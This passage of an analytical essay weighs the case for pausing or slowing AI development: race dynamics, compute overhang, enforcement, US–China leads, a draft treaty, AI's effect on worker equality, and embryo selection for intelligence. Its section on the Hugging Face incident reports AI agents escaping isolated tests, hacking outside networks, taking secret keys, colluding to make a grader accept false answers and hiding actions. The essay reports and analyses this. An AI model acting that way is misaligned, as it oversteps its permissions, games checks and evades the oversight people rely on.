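Carlsmith thinks this is less hopeless than it sounds. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, but he gives an example in which a country does better by holding back if its rival does too. The chance of human extinction is 50% if the country races and wins, and 60% if its rival wins. If both hold back, the chance falls to 10%, and the survivors live in a world somewhere between the ones the two countries would have chosen. Racing is still the better choice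 if the rival races, but if the rival holds back, it adds 40 percentage points to the risk of extinction. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but will each settle for a hare if they expect the others to leave.

The outcome still depends on how much each country fears the other. Suppose a country values a world under its own leadership at 1, extinction at 0 and a world under its rival's leadership at v, and values a shared world halfway between the two leaderships. If the rival holds back, racing is worth 0.5, and holding back is worth

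0.9 × (1 + v) ÷ 2

which is higher for any v above about 0.11. A government that regards its rival's victory as nearly as bad as extinction would therefore race even if it trusted the rival to stop. So would a government that did not believe in the 50% risk, and Carlsmith acknowledges that false beliefs could make the real situation worse than a stag hunt.

### What accumulates during a stop

While a rule forbids larger models, factories may keep producing chips and researchers may keep finding better algorithms. Developers could use all of this unused stock, called an overhang, as soon as the rule ended.

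If the computing power needed for a given performance halves every eight months, the same chips can do eight times as much after a two-year stop. If the stock of chips also grows fourfold each year, there will be 16 times as many. The first large training run afterwards could then have 128 times the effective computing power of the last one before the stop. Carlsmith worries that such a jump could harm a civilisation that has not adapted to the accumulated progress.

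After the jump, AI would be no more capable than uninterrupted development would have made it by the same date. But without the delay, companies would have released a series of models along the way, giving employers and security agencies time to respond to each one and safety researchers a chance to test it. The delay would instead give researchers two years to study the existing models. An overhang is therefore most dangerous when those years produce little safety progress and developers use the whole stock at once.

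Governments could prevent the sudden release. Carlsmith thinks the image of a single pause followed by a dam breaking often misleads people. He would prefer limits that apply at every new level of ability, so that developers would have to show that each step was safe. Governments could also restrict the supply of chips, though this would not limit the ideas.

Plan A would let chip production grow up to fourfold each year, and the review *Plan A by AI 2040* finds it quite uncertain how dangerous that is. A critic quoted in *AI 2040 Plan A* objects that the plan does nothing to stop or slow the research itself. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* defends the growth in computing power as long as countries cooperate, but recommends preparing for that cooperation to end through "mutually assured compute destruction", in which each side could destroy the other's chips if the agreement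 collapsed.

According to the same post, the collapse of an agreement is more likely to cause trouble than secret projects are, and is more neglected. An overhang is one reason a collapse could cause trouble. If an agreement ended suddenly after several years, each government would have a large stock of chips and ideas, a strong reason to use them before its rival did, and no inspectors to reassure it.

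### Enforcement

Carlsmith's greatest concern about restraint is that it could concentrate power. He is not very worried about regulation within a country. America's Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and an AI regulator could likewise approve new models without owning one. Companies would show it their safety evidence confidentially and keep competing.

Rival countries would find this arrangement much harder. International inspectors might have to learn how an American model worked to judge whether it was safe, and the United States would expect some of them to pass the details to China. Leaked methods would also help secret projects, which would shorten how long a stop could last. Governments could avoid the problem by pooling their work in one joint project, or one country could become strong enough to impose its rules on the rest, but in both cases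 very few people would control the most capable AI. Making sure nobody anywhere was doing forbidden research would take a degree of surveillance that Carlsmith finds "extremely scary".

Governments also need a response to a country that expels the inspectors. Carlsmith expects the threat of cyberattacks or military strikes on data centres to play some part, and suggests that countries could build approved data centres where they would be easy to attack. This might deter cheating, but someone would have to decide whether a discrepancy in the chip count was a clerical error or a hidden project, and a wrong decision could start a war between nuclear powers. Such a war could itself threaten humanity's future, particularly if the countries had AI weapons.

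Supporters of a treaty accept some of these drawbacks. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), which contains a full draft treaty, concedes that the United States would give up its technological lead and that verification might leak sensitive information. It argues that a race to superintelligence would be more dangerous.

Unrestrained development could concentrate power too, since a single company or government might win the race and dominate everyone else. A delay would give legislatures and courts more time to prepare for that. Even countries that don't fear losing control of AI might join an agreement to prevent a rival from seizing military supremacy. Carlsmith suggests dividing oversight among independent bodies and giving their powers an expiry date. He doesn't try to settle whether restraint would concentrate power more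 than racing would, but he worries most about plans in which one country or alliance, even a democratic one, uses AI-powered military dominance to restrain everyone else.

### Frozen leads and lost leads

A stop that everyone obeyed would still leave some developers with better models than others. In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. That gap amounted to eight points on Epoch's index of ability, which combines many tests. The leading closed models mostly belong to American companies and the leading open ones mostly come from China, so the figure also gives a rough idea of how far apart the two countries are in AI.

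The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models* finds that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. Eight points is also roughly the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) notes that the gap had widened slightly since the previous October. The gap may have changed again since May.

If the leaders stopped for a year with a four-month lead and the followers kept their usual pace, the followers would catch up after four months and finish the year eight months ahead. But they may slow down, because part of their progress comes from copying. In September three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from leading models, according to The Korea Times' *China bristles at Anthropic CEO's 'fearmongering' about its AI development*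 (2026). If the leaders released nothing new, there would be less to copy. The table shows how the result changes with these assumptions.

| Who stops for 12 months | Lead at the start | Followers' pace | Followers draw level | Position at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaders only | 4 months | Usual | After 4 months | Followers 8 months ahead |
| Leaders only | 4 months | Half | After 8 months | Followers 2 months ahead |
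| Leaders only | 8 months | Usual | After 8 months | Followers 4 months ahead |
| Everyone | 4 months | None | Never | Leaders 4 months ahead |

If only the leaders pause, therefore, their lead shrinks and rivals eventually overtake them. OpenAI's 11-day pause in September used up at most about a tenth of a four-month lead, so it was unlikely to change who was ahead. The extra year or two that Amodei wants would be long enough to do so. Carlsmith thinks writers on AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off, which matters because an authoritarian state that gained the lead might use AI to make its power permanent.

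If everyone stops at once, the gap stays the same and the leaders still have the better models, which can matter a great deal over a long stop. Rodriguez and Cox describe an expectation that AI frozen at today's level would still transform the world over 20 years on the scale of the internet. The owners of the best models would have those years to turn a small technical advantage into money and military strength.

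Governments could avoid this by setting a common ceiling that lets followers catch up with the leaders. In the example above, the gap would close in four months and nobody would pull ahead afterwards. However, the leading country would have to give up its lead. A freeze would preserve that lead, which makes it easier than a ceiling for the leading country to sign but harder for everyone else.

Unequal access can arise without any stop. In September OpenAI classified its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, as its first to reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability. It then limited the full cyber abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). OpenAI plans to widen access and relax the safeguards through a programme described in its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Until it does, the chosen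 organisations can search their software for weaknesses with a tool that others lack.

The restriction has an obvious justification, because a public release would have given criminals the same tool. It may also protect outsiders if the testers find and repair flaws in widely used software. But it lets one company decide who receives a powerful ability and for how long. During a worldwide freeze, no newer model would make the restricted one obsolete, so that decision could hold for many years.

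### China's objections

China objects to the American proposals of September mostly because they would preserve an American lead. Amodei wrote in an essay that a Chinese lead in AI would pose grave danger to the United States and the world. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted any slowdown to keep Beijing from overtaking the United States, and supported limits on China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and the abilities of American models. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times called these "containment provisions" and described the essay as a Cold War playbook. On the day Amodei's essay appeared, a senior Chinese security official published an essay accusing "certain nations" of using their advantage in AI to hinder innovation elsewhere.

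Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, was milder. He said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance, and called for AI's "open and inclusive development", according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). He neither offered to slow down nor ruled it out.

China is behind, so it has an interest in calling any limit unfair. But its objection is also reasonable, because under a slowdown combined with chip restrictions it would have to slow down and remain second. If the restrictions convinced China that it could never catch up, it might have more reason to build in secret. Washington, by contrast, fears that an agreement would let China catch up. Trump said that "whoever wins AI, wins", and by that standard letting China draw level would be a defeat.

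Amodei has proposed starting with easier agreements. The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI* describes several, ranging from a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, to shared tests before release, to a "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei argues that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" would do little harm to either country's strategic position. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the two governments agreed later in September to hold talks on AI, which is still far from agreeing on limits.

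### Partial stops and a verified worldwide halt

Open overtaking is the main danger of a pause by one company or country, and a halt that included every capable country would remove it. A company that pauses alone creates few of the other dangers. It can stop without warning, so nobody has time to rush development beforehand. Enforcing the pause takes no inspectors or military threats. Competitors also continue to release new models, so the world doesn't face a sudden jump when the company resumes.

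A verified worldwide halt has almost the opposite weaknesses. Long negotiations would give companies the most time to rush before it began. Good inspections would make secret projects smaller but would not rule them out, and they would require the strongest international authority, which would have the greatest potential for abuse. The halt could also freeze an existing lead or create a large overhang, though governments could avoid the first with a common ceiling and reduce the second by limiting chips.

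An agreement among only some countries would need inspectors and penalties, yet a country outside it might still overtake the members. They could try to prevent that by restricting chips or attacking data centres, but this would increase the risk of war. If a worldwide halt collapsed, its former members would be in much the same position, with added pressure from everything they had accumulated during the halt.

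## The case that rapid AI development opens the wider gap

Supporters of delay can admit that a halt might fail in some of these ways and still prefer it, because they expect superintelligence to open a wider gap than a delay would, and sooner. Embryo selection takes a generation, whereas AI companies release stronger models every few months. People who don't own the best AI would fall behind first, and the owners would too if they lost control of it.

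### From a short lead to a large gap

Suppose two companies are four months apart, and each speeds up by a factor of m once its models can do most of its research. The leader reaches that point first and spends four months at the higher speed while its rival continues at the old one. When the rival finally speeds up too, the leader's advantage, measured in months of progress at the old speed, has grown from 4 to

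4 × m

If AI makes progress three times faster, a four-month lead equals a year of progress at the ordinary rate. If AI makes progress ten times faster, the same four-month lead equals more than three years. Under a slowdown that prevented this jump in speed, the lead would still equal four months of ordinary progress. Nobody knows how large the jump would be, and a rival could narrow the gap by copying or stealing the leader's methods. But the calculation explains why people who expect AI to automate its own development worry about leads that would hardly matter in another industry.

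In a January 2026 essay, Amodei described powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", meaning millions of systems that are smarter than Nobel laureates and work at machine speed. Quartz reads the essay as a warning that power grows faster than the institutions meant to contain it. According to Alberto, two American companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, already dominate the frontier, and others will find it hard to catch up.

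*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that one to ten people at a private company, with little public oversight, might control the first superintelligence. If the system obeyed them, it might give them economic and military power that nobody could match. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, also fear that governments could concentrate power irreversibly by using AI for censorship and mass surveillance. They count a permanent dystopia as an existential catastrophe, alongside extinction. It is much harder to show that a division between enhanced and unenhanced people would be irreversible in this way.

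The estimate of one to ten people is a judgement rather than a measurement. Today's AI executives depend on thousands of employees, on chip suppliers and on governments that could seize their data centres. The argument requires superintelligence to remove that dependence before anyone else can react. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict instead that AI will change economies over decades, as electricity did, because people and organisations take a long time to adopt new methods. They also consider the usual conception of superintelligence incoherent. If they are right, a company with much better models would still need years to turn them into power, which would give rivals and legislators time to respond.

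### A treaty to prevent superintelligence

The draft agreement comes from four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned about superintelligence. They argue that developers are not on course to align a superintelligent system before they build it. Nobody can adjust a model's billions of internal numbers to give it a chosen goal, and companies still can't reliably stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules, which should be far easier. Many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10%, and the researchers consider even that unacceptable. They don't defend their view of alignment at length, but they say people who reject it could support a halt out of concern about war, unemployment or concentrated power.

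The agreement would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ calculations, a tenth of the figure in Sanders's bill. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller runs would be unrestricted. DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120B, two freely downloadable models from 2025, used roughly four and five times the limit, respectively. People could keep using existing models, and companies could develop specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

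Verification would start with the chips. Intelligence agencies and police would locate existing chips through sales records, power consumption and informants, and inspectors would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 16 H100s running at half their top speed would need two years to reach the banned amount of training, so small hidden clusters would not be very dangerous at first.

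Better algorithms would change that. The researchers estimate that the computation needed for a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, 16 hidden chips could do in five years what about 3,900 can do now, and eventually home computers would become dangerous. So the agreement would also ban research that makes general AI more capable. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and governments would check on them through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence gathering. The research ban seems the least certain part of the plan, because an idea is much easier to hide than a data centre.

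The United States and China would lead the governing council, and the aim is for every country to join. The researchers estimate that an American pause alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement would last perhaps a couple of years. The halt would have no fixed end and could last decades. Governments might lift it once alignment researchers had a record of success over many years and a single, internationally monitored project was ready to proceed cautiously.

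The plan would give governments considerable power over researchers and computing. Its defenders reply that building superintelligence on the present course would concentrate power far more. Their reply is convincing if superintelligence is a few years away, but if it is many decades away or impossible, the plan would concentrate some power to prevent a larger concentration that is distant or would never happen.

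### Slowing down without stopping

Hendrycks and colleagues trace catastrophic risks from AI to malicious users, competition, accidents inside organisations, and systems that escape control. Competition makes the other dangers worse, because a company or army that fears losing will use systems it doesn't trust, even though this is in nobody's interest. They argue for developing AI slowly enough to make the existential risk negligible, which they suggest means less than 0.001% a century. They add that even people who care mainly about humanity's future in space should accept the delay, since extinction would end that future.

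This standard is very strict. If the risk starts at 10% and research removes 5% of what remains each year, as in the earlier illustration, reaching 0.001% takes about 180 years. Even with a background risk of only 0.1% a year, the waiting rule implies ending the delay after little more than 30 years. Research that halved the remaining risk every year would reach the threshold in about 13 years. The threshold is therefore reasonable only for someone who thinks that safety research can progress very quickly or that the world is very safe without superintelligence.

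Amodei wants less time and expects to use it better because current models, unlike those of 2023, can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study this behavior directly. According to The Indian Express, he would use the time for alignment, testing, more careful operations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He also wants the public to have time to deliberate.

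Amodei's plan begins with outside evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access, as bank supervisors sometimes do. Companies in democracies would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian states. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed turning much of this into law. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reports that the government could block models it judged unsafe and companies would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. But Amodei thinks careful developers can make the risk of disaster very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with fixed odds.

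Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares the industry to a driver in thick fog somewhere near the Grand Canyon. He argues that the driver should stop, while Amodei is offering to go slightly slower. Anthropic has committed to waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve later ones. If superintelligence were six generations of models away, these waits would total 84 days. Amodei wants the law to require longer waits from everyone, but even six waits of 90 days would total only about a year and a half.

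Critics of regulation make the opposite complaint, that a coordinated slowdown might protect the leaders. The Blaze's *America doesn’t need Dario Amodei’s permission to build* (2026) argues that large companies can absorb the cost of safety rules more easily than new competitors can. It also notes that in 2019 OpenAI, where Amodei was then research director, withheld the full version of its GPT-2 model because of dangers that never materialised. The unequal cost of safety rules is a good reason to exempt small developers. The GPT-2 argument is weaker than it would have been a year ago, because the case for slowing down no longer rests only on predictions.

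### The Hugging Face incident

The hacking tests that led to July's attack were supposed to be isolated from the internet, though OpenAI had reduced some of the models' usual safeguards. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that the models communicated through unauthorised channels, exploited weaknesses in shared computer systems, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face and part of OpenAI's own research network. An internal research model that the public could not use was mainly responsible.

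About 1,200 agents took part in the cheating, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). Some of their test problems were impossible to solve. The agents divided up the work of finding ways to make an automated grader accept false answers, and the attack on Hugging Face became part of that effort. One agent wrote "We should obey collective" in its reasoning, stalled for a while, and then ran an experiment that would make it fail its own test.

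*After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that two months passed before anyone at OpenAI realised what the agents were doing. The agents also obtained secret keys that exposed some of the company's internal data on the public internet. Three researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigated, but OpenAI set the terms, allowed them in its offices for only a few days and limited their investigation to the week of the attack. OpenAI's own report covers the full two months, but in less depth.

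The investigators did not have time to read the records without help, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part in the hacking. METR's chief scientist said its analysis was often "very credulous" about the agents' own explanations. The investigators did not catch the model lying, but they were not confident they would have noticed. A thousand agents of roughly human ability had already produced more activity than people could check. A gap between machines and humans can therefore open through numbers and speed, before any single machine is much more intelligent than a person.

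Other companies have had similar trouble. A METR report in May documented 44 cases in which agents had knowingly acted against their users' intentions, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Some agents escaped from their test environments, invented results or tried to hide what they had done. The report covered internal models from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI.

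Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, writes in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the attack was a major warning shot and might be the last. She wrote that, compared with the incidents of six months earlier, it felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is one well-informed person's impression, and nobody has a way to measure that distance. Amodei grants that nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal, but he thinks the more capable swarm he fears could cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

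The incident is strong evidence that present systems can cooperate in serious misconduct and that a leading company can fail to notice. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. The agents were trying to pass a test, and these accounts contain no sign that they aimed for lasting power. They were also working with reduced safeguards on a task that rewarded hacking. Better isolation might have prevented the whole episode, in which case the lesson would be more about security than about the nature of advanced AI. Someone who expects alignment to improve along with ability can accept every detail of the incident and remain optimistic. But the incident does make it harder to assume that companies will take enough care while racing.

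### Whether AI makes workers more equal

The gap argument also depends on AI preventing the breakdown that a delay would cause. AI could do this, for example, by helping the least able people most. Rapid development would then reduce differences in ability that a delay would leave in place.

The best-known evidence comes from *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), which studied 5,179 customer-support workers. Their employer gradually introduced a tool that suggested replies during online chats, so the study could compare workers who had it with workers who didn't have it yet. The tool raised the number of problems workers resolved per hour by 14% on average, and nearly all of the gain went to new and less skilled workers. Workers who had the tool and two months' experience did as well as workers without it who had more than six months' experience. The tool was trained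 on past conversations, including those of the best workers, and seems to have spread their methods to the others.

Otis, Clarke, Delecourt and colleagues found the reverse in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (2024). They randomly gave some of 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs an AI business mentor on WhatsApp and the others a standard business guide. After several months, the mentor had made no difference to average revenue and profit, because gains at stronger businesses offset losses at weaker ones. The estimates vary between versions of the paper, and the table gives the range.

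Two larger studies of office work agree with the result from customer support. Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gave GPT-4 to a randomly chosen subset of 758 management consultants. Cui, Demirer, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three experiments in which companies gave an AI assistant to randomly chosen software developers.

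| Study | People | Measure | Weaker or newer performers | Stronger or more experienced performers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond | 5,179 support workers | Problems resolved per hour | +34% | Almost no change |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | 758 consultants | Quality of work | +43% | +17% |
| Cui and colleagues | 4,867 software developers | Completed tasks | +27% to +39% | +8% to +13% |
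| Otis and colleagues | 640 entrepreneurs | Revenue and profit | −8% to −10% | +15% to +20% |

A support worker can often send a suggested reply unchanged, whereas an entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business and then carry it out. This difference could lead AI to narrow the performance gap in one job and widen it in the other. Suppose one person scores 40 at a job and another scores 80. A tool that supplies ready-made answers worth 60 raises the first person to 60 and leaves the second at 80, so the gap shrinks from 40 points to 20. If a tool instead builds on each person's own judgement and raises their scores by 50%, they reach 60 and 120, and the gap grows to 60.

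On a task that the researchers had chosen because GPT-4 would get it wrong, consultants who used it were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer. So AI may narrow the gap between people on routine work but favour those with better judgement on other work. An often-cited study of scientists at a materials company should no longer count as evidence for the second effect. MIT, where its author was a student, announced in 2025 that it had no confidence in the data.

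Levelling may also last only while people have access to AI. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani et al., 2025), Turkish high-school students used an ordinary chatbot for mathematics practice. Their practice scores rose by 48%, but on a later exam without the chatbot they scored 17% lower than students who had never had it. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely prevented this drop. *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) studied 52 programmers learning an unfamiliar tool. Those who used AI averaged 50% on a test afterwards, compared with 67% for the rest.

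The support workers are an encouraging exception, because they kept some of their improvement when the tool broke down. But many users seem to have the extra ability only while they use the tool. This makes the equality fragile, because whoever controls the tool can take the ability away.

### Users, owners and replaced workers

These experiments all compare people who have the same tool, and none compares them with the company that owns it. In the example above, the owner might keep a private version whose answers are worth 150. The two workers would be closer together than before, but the owner would be far above both. If the public version improved more slowly than the private one, users could become more equal every year while falling further behind the owner.

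Something like this has already happened, at least briefly. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei said in October that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June. He presented this as a sacrifice, since the company probably gave up much of a several-month lead. But it also shows that a developer can have a much better model than its customers for four months. The research model behind most of July's attack was also private.

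As an AI tool improves, equal ability among its users becomes less valuable to them. If the ready-made answers in the example improved from 60 to 100, both workers would score 100 and the gap between them would close, but their employer would no longer have a reason to pay either of them to do that job. Income would then depend on who owned the machines, or on what governments redistributed from the owners.

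Early evidence about replacement is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen used American payroll records to study workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service. Their employment had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers since generative AI spread, mostly where AI tends to replace work rather than assist it. Young support workers were among those who gained most in the earlier experiment, but a tool that lets beginners perform like experienced workers may also let employers hire fewer beginners.

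Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), by contrast, found almost no effect on pay or hours in Denmark. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, they linked surveys of 25,000 workers in exposed occupations to official records and could rule out average effects larger than 2%. Their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do much long work by themselves. Most of the workplace experiments used even older models, so they are a poor guide to what happens once AI can do a whole job.

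### Whether broad access would close the gap

Accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible, reply that the owners of AI have a strong incentive to share it. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023) that a company makes the most money from a technology by selling it to as many people as it can. Computers and mobile phones were once expensive, then became cheap and almost universal. He has also cited the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovators in post-war America captured about 2% of the value their innovations created. If AI follows that pattern, rapid development would make nearly everyone more capable, and a delay would keep those benefits from the people who most need them.

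This depends on several things remaining true. Owners must earn more by selling their best model than by using it themselves, which could change once a model can run a business or design its own successor. Competition must be strong enough to keep prices low. Nordhaus's figure reflects an economy in which rivals soon copied most inventions, so it would be a poor guide to a company whose lead kept growing. People using the tool must also still have something to contribute, or access to it will not earn them a living.

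Access is also far from equal when the price is low. The *Anthropic Economic Index* of September 2025 reported that Singapore's share of Claude use was more than four times its share of the world's working-age population, while Nigeria's was about a fifth of its population share. These figures cover one company's product and may have changed since. Phones spread despite similar differences, but that took decades, and an intelligence gap among those who have AI could open in months.

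Some abilities are also dangerous to share. Hendrycks and colleagues cite an estimate that about 30,000 people have the skills and equipment to create a new pathogen, and warn that AI assistants could multiply that number many times over. In 1995 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which wanted to bring about the end of the world, killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway. Closing the gap in biological weapons expertise would give such a group the abilities of expert virologists.

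This gives supporters of delay a reply that doesn't assume companies are greedy. If developers release their strongest models to everyone, they give them to the few people who would misuse them, but if they restrict access, as OpenAI did with the hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra, they widen the gap between insiders and everyone else. Faster progress forces this choice more often and leaves less time to build defences between models. *AI as Normal Technology* is more confident in those defences and recommends making society resilient instead of restricting AI. The two positions are closer than they look, because resilience takes time to build. The draft agreement similarly says that defenders may eventually be able to protect every important computer system, but attackers could have the necessary AI first.

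A developer could sometimes give defenders a head start by offering them a new model before using it for its own purposes. Amodei's waiting period would allow this, although he proposes it for a different reason. While a company waited to build on its new model, hospitals and software makers could use it to find and fix their weaknesses. This would give the public some protection before the next model arrived, though the company would lose some of its private advantage.

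## The case for raising human intelligence during a delay

A halt to AI development would give researchers more time, but some of its supporters doubt that today's researchers could solve alignment however long they had. In a 2022 post, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that humanity "isn't going to solve the alignment problem". Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, notes that the post was ostensibly an April Fool's joke, but Yudkowsky has said much the same in earnest. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares want to halt AI development and then use the time to make people more intelligent, because those people might solve alignment or find another way out.

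A researcher who writes as TsviBT has set out this plan in detail and calls it human intelligence amplification, or HIA. In *HIA and X-risk part 1*, he says he had always taken it for granted that more human intelligence would be good. He wrote the essay because several people had asked him whether smarter people would build dangerous AI sooner.

### Why more intelligence might lower the risk

TsviBT starts with the reversal test, a thought experiment that Bostrom helped devise. Someone who thinks more intelligence would increase existential risk should ask whether less intelligence would reduce it. Few people believe it would. But if either change would increase the risk, people must already have exactly the safest level of intelligence, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

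TsviBT grants that this is not a proof. One weakness is that in the test, everyone's intelligence changes together, whereas enhancement would reach some people first. Someone could consistently think that the world would be safer if everyone were a little cleverer but more dangerous if a few people were much cleverer.

His next argument is that doing good usually takes more knowledge than doing harm. Anyone with a knife can cut a patient open, but surgery requires knowing where to cut and what to do afterwards. Similarly, an AI that causes enormous damage may be much easier to build than one that reliably helps people. Developers might also get only one attempt at a system powerful enough to kill everyone, so they would have to understand the problem beforehand rather than learn by trial and error. Extra intelligence should therefore help careful developers more than reckless ones. This is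 convincing if alignment is mainly a theoretical problem. But if researchers learn mostly by experimenting on one model after another, as Amodei expects, smarter people would speed up both safety and capability research.

Enhancement could also weaken the motive for building advanced AI. People want it largely for new medicines, cheap energy and longer lives, and a world with millions of brilliant scientists might get those without the risks of AI. A treatment for ageing would weaken Bostrom's case for an early launch. But companies and governments also want AI to beat their rivals, and getting the benefits another way would not remove that motive.

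*HIA and X-risk part 1* adds that smarter AI researchers would understand the danger better and might refuse to continue. Even those who wanted to continue would find it hard to ignore warnings from many people who were obviously more capable than they were. The behavior of today's AI companies is some evidence against this. Amodei and Altman both say the danger is serious, yet their companies have paused for days or weeks and then resumed, partly because each expects competitors to carry on. More intelligence might help them negotiate an agreement, but it would not by itself remove the reason to race.

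These arguments assume that enhancement is widely available, a condition TsviBT stresses. A small group that alone had it might escape society's control, or start to behave worse because it could. Widespread enhancement would make the majority better able to restrain anyone who built dangerous technology. TsviBT says in *New cause area*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, that the technology should be cheap, safe, legal and usable by anyone, and that a liberal democracy should develop it first.

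### A target of seven standard deviations

TsviBT wants many people with an IQ of 205, which is seven standard deviations above the average of 100. If IQ followed a bell curve that far, about one person in a trillion would reach this level naturally, so probably nobody alive does. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* says that alignment seems to require solving philosophical problems that the present population can't solve in the few decades available. He stops at seven because larger changes to the way humans develop would add unnecessary risk.

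The number is a judgement, since no IQ test can measure differences at that level and nobody knows how intelligent a person would have to be to solve alignment. If the problem is easier than TsviBT thinks, much smaller gains would help. If it has no solution, even people with an IQ of 205 could only confirm that and help keep AI from being built.

Some readers of *New cause area* preferred modest improvements for many people. One argued that the world needs people to carry out existing ideas more than it needs new ideas, so average intelligence should be raised everywhere. Another pointed to a charity that works to remove lead from the environment and, the reader claimed, raises IQ for less than a dollar a point. TsviBT thought this an excellent use of money if the figure was right. But it would not produce the exceptional thinkers he wants, and it could not raise IQ any further once the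 lead was gone.

### Choosing among embryos

Embryo selection is the only genetic method that parents can use today. In vitro fertilisation (IVF) usually produces several embryos. A laboratory reads the DNA of each and calculates a polygenic score, which predicts a trait from many genetic variants that each have a small effect. The parents then choose the embryo with the highest score.

Compared with the couple's average embryo, the best of n embryos has an expected gain in IQ points of about

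15 × r × 0.71 × E(n)

Here r is the correlation between the score and IQ, which is 0 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one. The 0.71 is included because siblings differ less than strangers do. About half of a population's genetic variance lies within families, and the square root of a half is 0.71. The best of n random draws exceeds the average by E(n) standard deviations, which is 1.16 for five embryos, 1.54 for ten and 3.24 for a thousand.

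A polygenic score that explains 5% of the variance in IQ has a correlation of about 0.22 with IQ, so choosing the highest-scoring of ten embryos gains about 3.7 points. Choosing from a thousand embryos would only roughly double that gain. Improving the score helps more. A score that explained four times as much of the variance would also double the gain, and geneticists can improve scores more easily than a couple can produce a thousand embryos.

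The formula needs a value of r that holds between siblings. *Suddenly, Trait-Based Embryo Selection* explains that early studies sometimes picked up genes that were merely common in well-off families. Such genes can help predict which of two strangers will have the higher IQ, but they are useless for choosing between two embryos with the same parents. Researchers therefore have to check whether the sibling with the higher genetic score also has the higher IQ.

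Estimates of the gain have varied widely, mostly because they assume genetic scores of different accuracy. Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo selection for cognitive enhancement*, estimated a gain of 11.5 points from selecting the best of ten embryos. Under the formula, that requires a score that explains half of the variation in IQ, far more than any existing score explains. The online analysis *Embryo selection* estimated that selection using scores based on common genetic variants could add at most about 9 points, and that using the best score available in 2016 would add about 3.

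Karavani, Zuk and colleagues (2019), in *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility*, tested embryo selection using real genomes. They paired the genomes of 919 young Greek men as if they were couples, simulated each pair's possible embryos, and scored them with the best IQ predictor then available, which explained 4.3% of the variance. Choosing from five embryos, a typical number for one round of IVF, gained about 2.5 IQ points, and choosing from ten gained about 3.

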